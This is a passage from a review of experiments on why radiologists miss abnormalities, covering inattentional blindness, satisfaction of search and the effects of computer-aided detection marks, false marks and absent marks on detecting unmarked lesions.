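*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on such misses, five of them in radiology. It describes the comparison between radiologists and untrained people as inconclusive because only four of the 49 participants noticed the gorilla. If training made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all four were radiologists.

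De Cassai, Negro and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology*, an online survey that asked 699 anaesthetists and trainees about the care of five simulated patients. The last patient's chest radiograph had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 respondents (4.9%) reported it. But those surveyed were planning an anaesthetic and do not read radiographs for a living.

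### A breast mass in place of a gorilla

The gorilla was not a sign of disease, so missing it would not harm a patient. It may also have been unusually easy to overlook, because it was black and the nodules were white. Hults and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people following white objects noticed an unexpected light grey object more often than a dark grey one.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used real abnormalities instead. Fifty radiologists, half of them residents, read a practice chest CT scan and then six more, marking every nodule of at least 3 mm. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the width of the smallest nodules they had to mark. The experimenters then asked the radiologists whether that scan had seemed different, whether they had noticed any other medically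 relevant finding, and whether there were signs of breast cancer or swollen lymph nodes.

Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the breast mass, and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. Williams and colleagues suggest that location explains the difference, since the mass lay outside the chest wall and the nodes lay inside it, closer to where the radiologists were searching. The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher, because two of the radiologists who said there were signs of breast cancer also said they had noticed no other relevant finding, so they may have been guessing.

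To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan online to 30 other radiologists. Each had a list of abnormalities that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blocked lung artery, and ticked the ones they saw. Only one radiologist missed the mass. Nobody reported a mass or swollen nodes on a normal scan.

| Unexpected item | Task | Missed | 95% interval |
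|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Search for nodules | 20 of 24 (83%) | 63–95% |
| Breast mass | Search for nodules | 33 of 50 (66%) | 51–79% |
| Swollen lymph nodes | Search for nodules | 15 of 50 (30%) | 18–45% |
| Breast mass | Tick findings on a list | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0–17% |
| Swollen lymph nodes | Tick findings on a list | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2–27% |

The intervals are wide because each radiologist can be tested fairly only once. After a reader has noticed something odd, or has been asked about it, the next oddity is no longer unexpected. But the intervals for the breast mass do not overlap, so chance differences between small groups cannot plausibly explain the result.

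The intervals do not cover the uncertainty from using a single scan. Testing another 500 radiologists on the same scan would not show how often they miss a smaller mass or one elsewhere. The radiologists also saw the scan only at the display settings for examining lungs.

Because of the list, the second experiment tests whether radiologists can see the mass when something reminds them to look for it. It does not measure how many would miss the mass if they were told only to report anything abnormal. That miss rate is probably between 3% and 66%.

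### Looking time and experience

Radiologists who noticed the mass had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for those who missed it (p = .03). Looking times varied widely among those who missed it (a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds), so a few of them probably looked at it for a long time and many only very briefly or not at all. Many of these misses may therefore have been search errors, unlike most misses of the gorilla. People keep looking at a mass once they have noticed it, so the difference in average looking time doesn't show that looking longer would have helped.

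Williams and colleagues argue that the radiologists did not miss the abnormalities by stopping too soon, because those who noticed them spent about as long on the scan, and covered about as much of it, as those who did not. Their data are too weak to support this. Radiologists who missed the mass spent 122 seconds on the scan and those who noticed it spent 145, but the statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether the difference was real. In the paper's table, radiologists who missed the lymph nodes spent 106 seconds and those who noticed them spent 140 (p = .049), but Williams and colleagues write in the text that those who noticed took less time. If the table is right, a shorter search may have contributed to the lymph nodes being missed.

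Experience did not help radiologists notice the mass. Those who noticed it had an average of 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it had 12.1. Chest imaging specialists were no more likely to notice it than other radiologists, and neither were radiologists who found more of the nodules.

Studies in other fields give little reason to expect that expertise protects against inattentional blindness. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item, but the studies were too small to establish whether expertise slightly helps or slightly harms. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print.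 They attribute this to the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant information. In radiology, the same skill would be a disadvantage if it filtered out a second disease.

### How this differs from satisfaction of search

In inattentional blindness, unlike in satisfaction of search, the reader misses something they were not looking for, and they need not have found anything else first. A radiologist searching for lung nodules could miss a breast mass even if the lungs are healthy.

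The lungs in Williams's last scan contained 11 nodules, so finding some of them might have contributed to the misses through satisfaction of search. The second experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause, because 29 of the 30 radiologists reported nodules on the same scan and nearly all of them also reported the mass. However, they didn't have to mark every nodule, so the search took less effort.

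The two effects may also differ in who is prone to them. Hults and colleagues report that people who do worse on tests of vigilance miss more second targets after finding a first. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that standard measures of cognitive ability barely predict who will notice an unexpected object. A hospital might therefore be able to reduce satisfaction of search by selecting or training radiologists, but this would probably do little against inattentional blindness.

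Williams's experiment may not have measured inattentional blindness under the strict definition that Hults and colleagues use. Radiologists know that chest scans sometimes show breast masses, so some may have been watching for one. The scan also contained a second unexpected abnormality, in the lymph nodes, and noticing it could have alerted a radiologist to look for more. Both problems should make the mass easier to notice, so they cast more doubt on whether the misses were inattentional blindness than on how common such misses are.

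### Findings that readers half expect

Much of what radiologists miss in practice doesn't fit neatly into either satisfaction of search or inattentional blindness. An incidental finding is a possibly important abnormality that was not the main object of the search, such as lung cancer on a radiograph taken to check for pneumonia. Radiologists are responsible for reporting these findings and, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, train to detect them, so the findings are less unexpected than a gorilla. Missing one also doesn't always fit satisfaction of search, in which a reader misses one abnormality after finding another, because an incidental finding can be the only abnormality in the image.

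Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, recreated the problem in the laboratory. Observers memorised three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture, then searched displays of photographs for any of the six. The specific objects stood for the disease the doctor suspects, and the categories for incidental findings.

When both kinds of target were equally common, observers missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the category items. When the category items appeared on only a tenth of the displays, observers missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category items. The observers had memorized the categories, so they knew to look for the items they missed. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people may decide when to stop searching based partly on how long the easier targets take to find, which leaves too little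 time for the harder ones. On this account, a person can stop too soon without having found anything in that display.

A third experiment tested directly for satisfaction of search. Observers found 96.4% of specific objects and 63.4% of category items that appeared alone. If finding one did not affect finding the other, they should find both in about 61% of displays that contained one of each (0.964 × 0.634). They found both in 61.6%, so finding the expected target had not made them worse at finding the other kind.

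Wolfe and colleagues predict that, if the laboratory task is a good model, radiologists will report incidental findings about equally often whether or not the patient has the disease that prompted the scan. Hospitals could check this in their records. If radiologists report fewer incidental findings when that disease is present, satisfaction of search is probably adding to the misses.

The misses are hard to prevent. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried to remind observers of the categories by occasionally drawing a red box around one object and asking whether it was a target. Observers missed only 2% of the boxed targets but kept missing category items in the ordinary displays. Asking for separate answers about the specific objects and the categories did not help much. A checklist that required an answer for every target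 reduced the misses considerably but made the search much slower.

The red boxes resemble AI marks, and the result suggests that marks help with the object inside them without making people more alert to similar objects elsewhere.

Hospital records show that misses of this kind are common. *Prevalence and Reporting Rates of Extraspinal Findings*, a study of spine MRI at a Ghanaian hospital, found that radiologists' reports omitted 39 of 107 clinically significant abnormalities outside the spine. Hults and colleagues describe a study of 60 patients with known brain lesions, in which neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients during routine readings. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

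### Seen but not reported

Some radiologists who left an abnormality out of the report may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Williams partly addressed this problem by asking radiologists directly whether they had noticed the mass, since their task was only to mark nodules. But a radiologist with a vague impression of something odd might still have answered no.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments that tested this possibility with a total of 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line also appeared on one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When this group had to say which side the line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

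If some of these people knew the side and the rest guessed, the share who knew is x in:

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 0.636

This gives x = 0.27, so about a quarter of those who denied noticing anything had some information about the line. Alternatively, most of them may have had a very faint impression of it. In another experiment, 71% of people who were shown an extra object reported one, as did 7% of people who were shown none. People were much more likely to deny an object that was there than to report one that was not, which indicates a high decision threshold.

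These participants saw a simple display for a fifth of a second, so the figures may not apply to radiologists scrolling through a scan. Even if a quarter of the radiologists who missed the breast mass had some awareness of it, about half of the 50 radiologists would still have had none. An experiment could test for this awareness by asking radiologists who deny seeing a mass which breast it was in.

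### Software that looks for one kind of lesion

A nodule detector might narrow a radiologist's task much as Williams's instructions did. The radiologist has to accept or reject each box the detector draws, and after many scans the work may become mostly checking these boxes. A breast mass would then be unexpected, even though the radiologist is still responsible for reporting it. Unlike perceptual set, this narrowing could begin before the radiologist has found anything.

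The closest medical evidence comes from surgery. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 surgeons and trainees guided a camera through the nasal passages of a model cadaver. Fifteen of them saw outlines of important structures drawn over the picture, and the other 17 used an ordinary display. The outlines made navigation more accurate, but only one person who had them noticed a stray screw, compared with seven who did not.

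A later experiment suggests that the amount of work matters more than the outlines. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation, with or without an overlay, and the overlay made little difference to whether they noticed a stray swab. But only three of the 39 who had to count instrument movements noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. A nodule detector could therefore leave a radiologist with more attention for everything else if it makes finding nodules easier, or with less if it produces many false marks that the radiologist has to judge.

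Narrowing the search does not always reduce detection. In another study covered by the review, experimenters told radiologists that abdominal CT scans came from either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the named organ more thoroughly than the other, but the number of abnormalities they found in the two did not differ significantly.

Williams's 66% is probably too high an estimate for radiologists using a nodule detector, because participants in that experiment were asked only to look for nodules. In a hospital, radiologists know that other findings count and that the software does not detect them. A brief search of PubMed, arXiv and the web found no recent reader study measuring how often radiologists using AI miss findings the software does not target.

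Such a study could have radiologists read a series of scans with or without a nodule detector, with a breast mass in the last scan. For some readers, that last scan should contain no nodules and no boxes. If those using the detector still miss the mass more often, neither a found nodule nor a box on that scan can be the cause. Reassurance is also unlikely to be the cause if they know that the software does not check the breasts. The remaining explanation would be that using the software had narrowed what they were looking for.

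Adding programs for other kinds of lesion would help with the kinds that developers anticipate. *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities*, for example, describes software for finding adrenal abnormalities, which radiologists often neglect on lung-screening scans. A more general model might not solve the problem, because it may be given too narrow a task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that AI models with a narrow task leave out important findings they would otherwise report.

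## The direct test with computer prompts in 2007

In 2007, Berbaum and colleagues repeated their added-nodule experiment with computer prompts, the term older papers use for AI marks. Developers had designed the software to make radiologists consider possible cancers, but the Iowa group thought it might also prevent satisfaction of search. One reason it might is that a prompt saves the reader time finding the nodule, which the reader could use to search the rest of the film.

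Sixteen readers interpreted 57 chest radiographs, each once with an added nodule and once without. About half of the radiographs had native abnormalities. The experimenters placed the prompts themselves, one on every added nodule and none anywhere else. This simulated a detector that never overlooks a nodule or marks normal tissue, which no real product achieves.

### Judging the prompt first

The prompt was a white dot on a small copy of the radiograph, printed on the reader's paper response sheet. Readers were told to check that place on the film, tick a box to accept or reject the prompt, and rate their confidence if they accepted it. They then drew any other abnormalities on the copy and rated each one from 1 (suspicious, but probably normal) to 4 (definitely abnormal).

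This procedure reduced a problem with the earlier experiments, in which readers could find the native abnormality first or overlook the nodule altogether. The dot showed readers where the nodule was from the start. They could still look over the film before turning to the sheet, but the order of the task made it likely that most dealt with the nodule first.

The dot was much less intrusive than a modern AI mark because it was on paper. A box drawn on the image stays in view throughout the search and can keep attracting the reader's eyes, while the dot was out of sight whenever the reader looked at the film. If marks do harm mainly by being conspicuous, the 2007 experiment probably underestimates that harm.

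### No protection for the other abnormalities

Readers reported more nodules with prompts than in the group's original experiment without them (49 against 43, P < .01). The paper's abstract gives no unit, but these are probably averages per reader out of 57 added nodules, or 86% against 75%. If so, readers did not accept every prompt, because they left out about one in seven of the correctly prompted nodules.

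Readers detected the native abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it (one-tailed P < .05). This area is the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal film as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A simple model gives an idea of how many abnormalities a drop of 0.03 represents. Suppose readers notice a share *a* of the native abnormalities and always rate those films above the normal ones. They overlook the rest, and rank those films correctly only half the time. Then:

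area = a + (1 − a) / 2 = 0.5 + a / 2

An area of 0.68 gives a = 0.36, and an area of 0.65 gives a = 0.30. In this model, each reader would overlook about two more of the 28 or so native abnormalities when the film also had a marked nodule. Real readers also give intermediate ratings, so this is only a rough estimate.

The statistical evidence for the drop is modest, since a two-tailed P value might be above .05. But a one-tailed test was reasonable because earlier experiments had found a loss of accuracy.

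Berbaum and colleagues found no significant difference between the size of this effect and its size without prompts (P = .52), but the comparison could easily have missed the difference if prompts had halved the effect or increased it by half. If the 0.03 drop just passed the one-tailed test with 16 readers, its standard error was about 0.017, or about 0.012 if the P value was close to .01. If the earlier experiment was equally precise, prompts would have had to change the effect by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 to produce a significant difference.

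It could also have missed any extra harm from the nodules that readers reported only because of the prompts. If only reported nodules interfere with the search, reporting 49 instead of 43 should increase the effect by about a seventh, from 0.030 to 0.034.

The experiment shows that a perfect mark on one lesion is not enough to preserve readers' accuracy on the others. Readers still detected the native abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present, even though the prompts marked it more reliably than any real software could.

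### Whether the readers searched less

Readers also seemed to demand more evidence before reporting a native abnormality than readers in the earlier experiments did (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggested that this stricter threshold might indicate less visual search. This is plausible because skipping part of a film can look like a stricter threshold. Eye tracking in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere* also supports the suggestion, since untrained observers doing a laboratory task examined less of the display when they had computer marks.

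But the Iowa researchers did not record where their readers looked, and they compared experiments run at different times. Changing the task between experiments can have a large effect on accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues found a 0.07 gap in accuracy between the checklist readers and those who thought aloud, more than twice the drop that the marked nodule produced in 2007.

Readers may also have become stricter over the years for reasons unrelated to prompts. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* reports that, on images without an added nodule, the midpoint for false reports of other abnormalities was 18.5% in the group's film experiments of 1990 and 2000 but 11.5% in 2015. The 2015 readers had no prompts, so prompts can't explain the drop. The 2015 experiment used different images, which may account for some of the change, but the same uncertainty applies to any comparison between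 2007 and 1990.

The stricter threshold alone is also weak evidence that readers searched less, because readers in the 2015 study became stricter without any change in total inspection time. This doesn't refute the suggestion about prompts, since readers can take the same total time but spend less of it searching the rest of the image.

The wording of the instructions is another possible cause. Readers in 2007 had instructions to avoid "over calling" and to consult a posted list of features that they should generally ignore. If this was stressed less in the earlier instructions, the 2007 readers would have reported fewer doubtful findings even with an equally thorough search. Seeing a fairly clear nodule first on each marked film might also have made a faint patch of haze seem less worth reporting by comparison.

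Films without a dot could help to separate these explanations. If readers were stricter than their predecessors on those films too, the cause would have to be something that affected the whole session, such as the instructions, the choice of readers or the general experience of working with prompts. If they were stricter only on films with a dot, the prompt would be a much more likely cause, and eye tracking could then show whether readers had looked at less of the film.

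### Every prompt was on a real nodule

The larger problem is that readers saw only films with both the nodule and the prompt or with neither, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.65 is the combined effect of the two. The nodule may have caused the whole drop, the prompt may have contributed to it, or the prompt may have helped readers but by less than the nodule hurt them.

General reliance on the computer is an unlikely explanation, because readers used the same simulated detector on both versions of each film. They also had little reason to take a missing dot as evidence that the rest of the film was normal, because the prompts were only for nodules. The 57 films were probably the same ones used in the checklist trial, and according to AuntMinnie, the native abnormalities in those films included some in the great vessels, chest wall and abdomen.

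The earlier film experiments provide a version of the missing comparison because they show the effect of a nodule without a prompt. Readers became less accurate even without prompts, so the prompt is unlikely to have caused the whole effect in 2007. But these experiments cannot show what a prompt adds to the effect of a nodule, for the same reasons that the comparison of thresholds is unreliable. None of the Iowa chest-film experiments shows what happens when a prompt points to normal tissue.

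*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, a later experiment from the same group, compared readings with and without prompts more directly. Residents and fellows read 51 chest CT examinations, 24 of which showed subtle nodules. They were then invited back to reread the scans that showed other abnormalities, with simulated prompts for the nodules. With the prompts, they detected nodules much more accurately. They detected the other abnormalities as accurately as before, and sooner.

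This is encouraging. Readers had detected the subtle nodules poorly without help, so the prompts often gave them both a mark and a nodule they would otherwise have missed, apparently without reducing their detection of the other abnormalities. However, they had already read these scans once, and familiarity could have made the other abnormalities easier to find, hiding some harm from the prompts. A fairer test would give half of the readers the prompts in the first session and the other half in the second.

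### The four conditions that would separate mark from lesion

To separate the effect of a mark from the effect of a lesion, researchers need four versions of each film:

- neither an added nodule nor a mark
- an added nodule without a mark
- a mark on normal tissue, without an added nodule
- an added nodule with a mark on it

The abnormality the experiment measures, such as haze at the lung base, stays unmarked and identical in all four versions. Researchers also need the same four versions of films without that abnormality, to tell whether readers have become less accurate or have only raised their threshold for reporting it.

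The 2007 experiment measured only the first and last of these conditions. Suppose that its results, 0.68 and 0.65, are exactly right. Several accounts fit both figures and differ only in what they predict for the other two conditions:

| Account | Neither | Nodule alone | Mark alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nodule does harm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the mark does harm | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
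| Either one does all the harm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Each does half the harm | 0.68 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.65 |
| The nodule does harm, and so does a mark the reader accepts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.65 |

The earlier experiments without prompts are strong evidence against the account in which only the mark does harm. They help much less in choosing among the other accounts, which differ mainly on the effect of a mark on normal tissue. If accuracy stays at 0.68 with such a mark, the mark does not act like a found abnormality. If accuracy falls to 0.65, a mark can do as much harm as a nodule even when it surrounds no abnormality.

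A smaller fall would be harder to interpret. A mark might draw the reader's eyes a little on every film, or it might do harm only when the reader accepts it as a nodule. Comparing films on which readers accepted the mark with films on which they rejected it would not show which explanation is right, because readers who accept false marks may be less careful in general. Researchers could instead put some marks on tissue that looks like a nodule and others on tissue that plainly does not, choosing at random which readers see which. If marks do harm only when readers accept them, the convincing marks should do more harm.

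A convincing false mark complicates this test because it also takes longer to judge, which may leave readers less time to look for the haze. Researchers should therefore record how long readers spend on the marked spot and on the rest of the film.

Readers might also detect the haze better with a marked nodule than with an unmarked one, because a mark that shows them where the nodule is could leave more time for everything else. The 2007 figures do not rule this out, since accuracy with an unmarked nodule might have been, for example, 0.64.

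The table leaves out reassurance, which can affect all four conditions because the haze is unmarked in each. Measuring it would require adding films that readers interpret without any software. The films with an unmarked nodule would also give some evidence of it. A reader who notices that the software missed the nodule has less reason to trust it about the rest of the film, and so might detect the haze better than on a film with neither a nodule nor a mark.

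The experiment would be difficult to run. If the four conditions were equally common, half of the marks would be false and readers would soon learn to ignore them. Adding films with correctly marked nodules would solve this. For example, an experiment with 25 films in each condition has 50 marks, 25 of them false. Another 150 films with correct marks would lower the share of false marks to 25 in 200, or 12.5%, and the software would miss the same percentage of the nodules. But each reader would then have to read 250 films.

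Sixteen readers would probably be too few. At the precision of the 2007 experiment, researchers would need roughly 20 to 40 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.03 caused by a mark alone, and about four times as many for a drop of 0.015. Readers might also begin to recognise films seen in four versions. Showing each reader only one version of each film, as Hollingworth and colleagues did with their forest scenes, would avoid this but require still more readers or more films.

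## Earlier detection software and the lesions it left unmarked

Every prompt in the 2007 test was on a real nodule, so the Iowa group could not find out what effect a mark has when there is no lesion under it. Mammography researchers had already studied this, because detection software marks a good deal of normal tissue. They had some reason to expect harm, because Krupinski and colleagues had found in earlier experiments with chest images that radiologists reading with marks became much worse at detecting unmarked lung nodules.

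### Five displays of the same mammograms

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms from 120 cases. The images showed 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Each radiologist read every case five times, at least ten days apart, once without marks and four times with them. The four marked displays had marks on either 90% or 50% of the lesions, and either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists saw the marks first and could then switch them off and on.

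Real software tends to miss faint lesions, so comparing marked with unmarked lesions usually means comparing easy ones with hard ones. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random which lesions to leave unmarked. The false marks were the software's own errors, mostly places it had wrongly rated as highly suspicious.

The most accurate marks (90% of lesions, 0.5 false marks per image) improved the radiologists' overall performance, and performance fell as the marks got worse (P < .01 for both). Gur (2005), in *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*, reprints the full paper, which gives these averages per radiologist:

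| Lesions marked | False marks per image | Unmarked lesions | Unmarked lesions missed | Of these, found without marks | Marked lesions missed but found without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 47 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

When half of the lesions had marks, the extra false marks raised the number of unmarked lesions missed from 14.4 to 18.0, but this increase was not significant (P = .16). The number of missed lesions that the same radiologist had found without marks rose significantly, from 3.0 to 5.7 (P = .03). All seven radiologists missed more unmarked lesions with the extra false marks. If false marks made no difference, the chance of all seven changing in the same direction would be about 1 in 64. This is fairly good evidence about these 47 lesions, but weaker evidence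 about lesions in general.

Radiologists are inconsistent, so missing a lesion they found on another day is not in itself a sign of harm. The last column of the table gives an idea of how inconsistent they are. In the display with 50% of lesions marked and few false marks, radiologists missed 4.6 lesions that they had found without marks, even though each was now marked. They missed only 3.0 such lesions among those left unmarked, so there is no clear sign that a few false marks did any harm. With more false marks, the number rose to 5.7 for unmarked lesions but only to 4.9 for marked ones, so the additional false marks mainly harmed the detection of unmarked lesions.

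It is less clear whether the radiologists saw these lesions less well or were more reluctant to report them. Zheng and colleagues plotted hits against false alarms for each display, but not separately for marked and unmarked areas.

### Whether the unmarked lesions were harder

Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, reported a much larger loss. A single radiologist ignored every marked region and searched only the rest of the image. The radiologist detected 43% to 60% of the unmarked lesions, depending on the display, compared with 76% of lesions without marks. Detection of unmarked lesions also fell when false marks increased from 0.5 to 2 per image (P < 0.05).

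The first of these comparisons is weaker than it looks. The 76% is the reader's rate for the display without marks, while the lower figures cover only the lesions left unmarked in the other displays. Choosing those lesions at random makes them equally hard on average, but a small sample can still be harder than the rest by chance.

This seems to have happened in the 2001 experiment. The radiologists missed more than half of the ten unmarked lesions when 90% of lesions had marks, but only 31% to 38% of the 47 unmarked lesions when 50% had marks. They had missed nearly all of the same lesions without any marks, so the marks did not cause the higher rate. Anyone who compared detection of those ten lesions with detection of the whole set would have wrongly concluded that the marks did harm, when the ten lesions were just harder to detect.

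Poller and colleagues used the same numbers of cases, masses and clusters as the 2001 experiment, and the same four kinds of marking. They probably also used the same images, so their result is not independent confirmation, and their gap of 16 to 33 percentage points may include the same error. The comparison between few and many false marks is more reliable because the proportion of unmarked lesions was the same in both.

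The radiologist's unusual task was to ignore marked regions, so time spent deciding whether to accept each mark cannot explain why extra false marks reduced detection elsewhere. But more false marks also meant more tissue to skip, and the radiologist may have skipped an unmarked lesion close to a false mark.

### Harm without a lesion under the mark

The effect of false marks suggests that a mark can reduce detection of lesions elsewhere even when the mark is on normal tissue. In the 2001 experiment, 75 of the 85 abnormal cases contained only one lesion. If that lesion had no mark, every mark in the case was on normal tissue. A second real lesion therefore cannot explain most of the extra misses.

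This comes close to the condition missing from the 2007 test, a mark on normal tissue without an added nodule. However, the 2001 comparison set an average of about one false mark per case against about three and a half, rather than one against none. Three or four marks may distract a radiologist in a way that a single box does not. The radiologists may also have accepted some of the false marks as lesions, and a false find could end or narrow the search as a real one might.

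Reassurance is a less natural explanation. When software marks more normal tissue but the same number of lesions, lesions make up a larger share of what it leaves unmarked, so a radiologist who reasoned correctly would trust the unmarked areas less. But radiologists may not reason this way, and software that marks so many places could seem to miss very little.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found a more direct sign of a narrower search in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere*. They tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers who looked for targets in visual noise, either without marks or with marks on 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. Observers with marks detected more targets overall, but they examined less of the display and missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets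 in searches without marks. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was. Observers again examined less of the display but were not significantly worse at detecting unmarked targets. A narrower search therefore does not always lead to more misses, and it may affect radiologists less, since they know where lesions tend to occur.

### Mammograms with no useful mark

Software can also do harm when it marks nothing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, using 60 cases, 30 of which contained cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cases with cancer, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

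Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, printed on paper. Their results were so poor that Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge the same cases without software. Readers had to decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. The percentages of correct decisions were:

| Type of case | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
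| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for cancers with no marks (p < 0.000001). Readers of these cases could not have been distracted by a mark or stopped searching because they took one for an abnormality. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as a sign that the case was normal. They might then have searched less carefully or dismissed something doubtful because the software had not marked it.

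The readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output. If they did, dismissal is the more likely explanation, but nobody tracked their eye movements.

The figures for cases without marks suggest that readers using the software were less accurate and set a stricter threshold for recall. With software, they recalled 21% of the cancers and 6% of the normal cases, which gives a d′ of about 0.75. Without it, they recalled 46% and 12%, for a d′ of about 1.07. Their threshold was about 1.55 standard deviations above the average normal case with software and about 1.17 without it. These figures are rough because they combine all the readers and depend on only nine cancers.

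Part of the difference may also come from the readers. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with software recalled fewer cancers even when the software had marked them correctly. That difference of nine percentage points was not significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been stricter about recall in general. The difference was not much larger, at 13 points, for cancers with marks only in the wrong places, so the study is weak evidence that a misplaced mark draws readers away from a cancer. The 25-point difference for cancers with no marks is better evidence that the absence of marks reassures readers.

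After six experienced readers had reviewed the cancers, Alberdi and colleagues classed six of them as probably invisible on a mammogram, including four of the nine with no marks. When these four are excluded, readers with software recalled 33% of the cancers with no marks, and readers without it recalled 54% (p < 0.001). Excluding all four may be too strict, because the published percentages imply that readers without software recalled them more than a third of the time, but recalled only 12% of the normal cases with no marks. These readers may have seen something, or they may have recalled the women because their breasts were dense and the films poor.

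The readers also had good reason to trust the software too much. Everyone in the first group had taken part in an earlier British trial of the same product. Among the cases with no marks in each set of 60 in that trial, only one or two were cancers and 6 to 11 were normal. In the new set, a third of the cases with no marks were cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Their trust might have been reasonable in the earlier trial, so the new results probably exaggerate how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary use because the absence of marks reassured them.

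Reassurance can also be useful. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the earlier trial, in which the same readers had judged every case with and without software, and found that the software had not changed average performance. But on normal cases that readers had been unsure about, decisions tended to be more correct with the software. Cancers showed no such pattern. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the absence of marks helped readers decide against recalling healthy women.

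A larger American study found a similar effect on lesions that were known to be visible. According to Patient Care Online, a news site for clinicians, Taplin and colleagues selected 341 screening mammograms from more than 56,000. When the software left such a lesion unmarked, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. Taplin suggested that the doctors may have trusted the program's interpretation over their own. This comparison avoids the doubt about invisible cancers, but it does not separate reassurance from distraction, because marks elsewhere on the same mammogram could also have influenced the doctors.

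### Polyps in a moving view

Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, used eye tracking to study marks in CT colonography. In this examination, a computer turns a CT scan into a view from inside the bowel, and the reader moves through it looking for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers recorded 15 videos of this view, each with one polyp, and made a version of each with a mark and a version without. Seventeen experienced and 25 inexperienced readers watched the videos.

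Readers looked at the polyp slightly sooner when it had a mark, after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58. They correctly identified 87% of polyps with marks and 74% without (p < 0.001). The marks also held inexperienced readers' gaze for longer.

AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), a news report on the study, states that readers spent more time interpreting the scans with marks, but the measurements it lists do not support this. Readers took less time to identify the polyps when marks were shown. Marks held the gaze for longer only among inexperienced readers, and that finding covers the time spent looking at the mark or polyp, not total reading time.

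A mark that holds the reader's gaze could do more harm in a moving view than on a mammogram, where the radiologist can still search the rest of the image afterwards. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that readers have only a short window in which to see a polyp before it moves off the screen. A reader who keeps looking at a mark during a recorded fly-through may therefore miss a polyp elsewhere in the view.

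Each video contained only one polyp, so the experiment could not show whether a marked polyp makes readers miss an unmarked one. Helbren and colleagues raised this possibility and wanted future studies to test it, along with the effect of false marks. Halligan treated the results as a reason to stay vigilant when using the software, not to stop using it.

The benefit for marked polyps is large enough to hide a serious loss among unmarked ones. If software marked 90% of polyps and readers found 87% of those, as in this study, they would find 78% of all polyps even if they missed every unmarked one. That is still more than the 74% they found without marks.

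## Eye tracking of radiologists who use current AI

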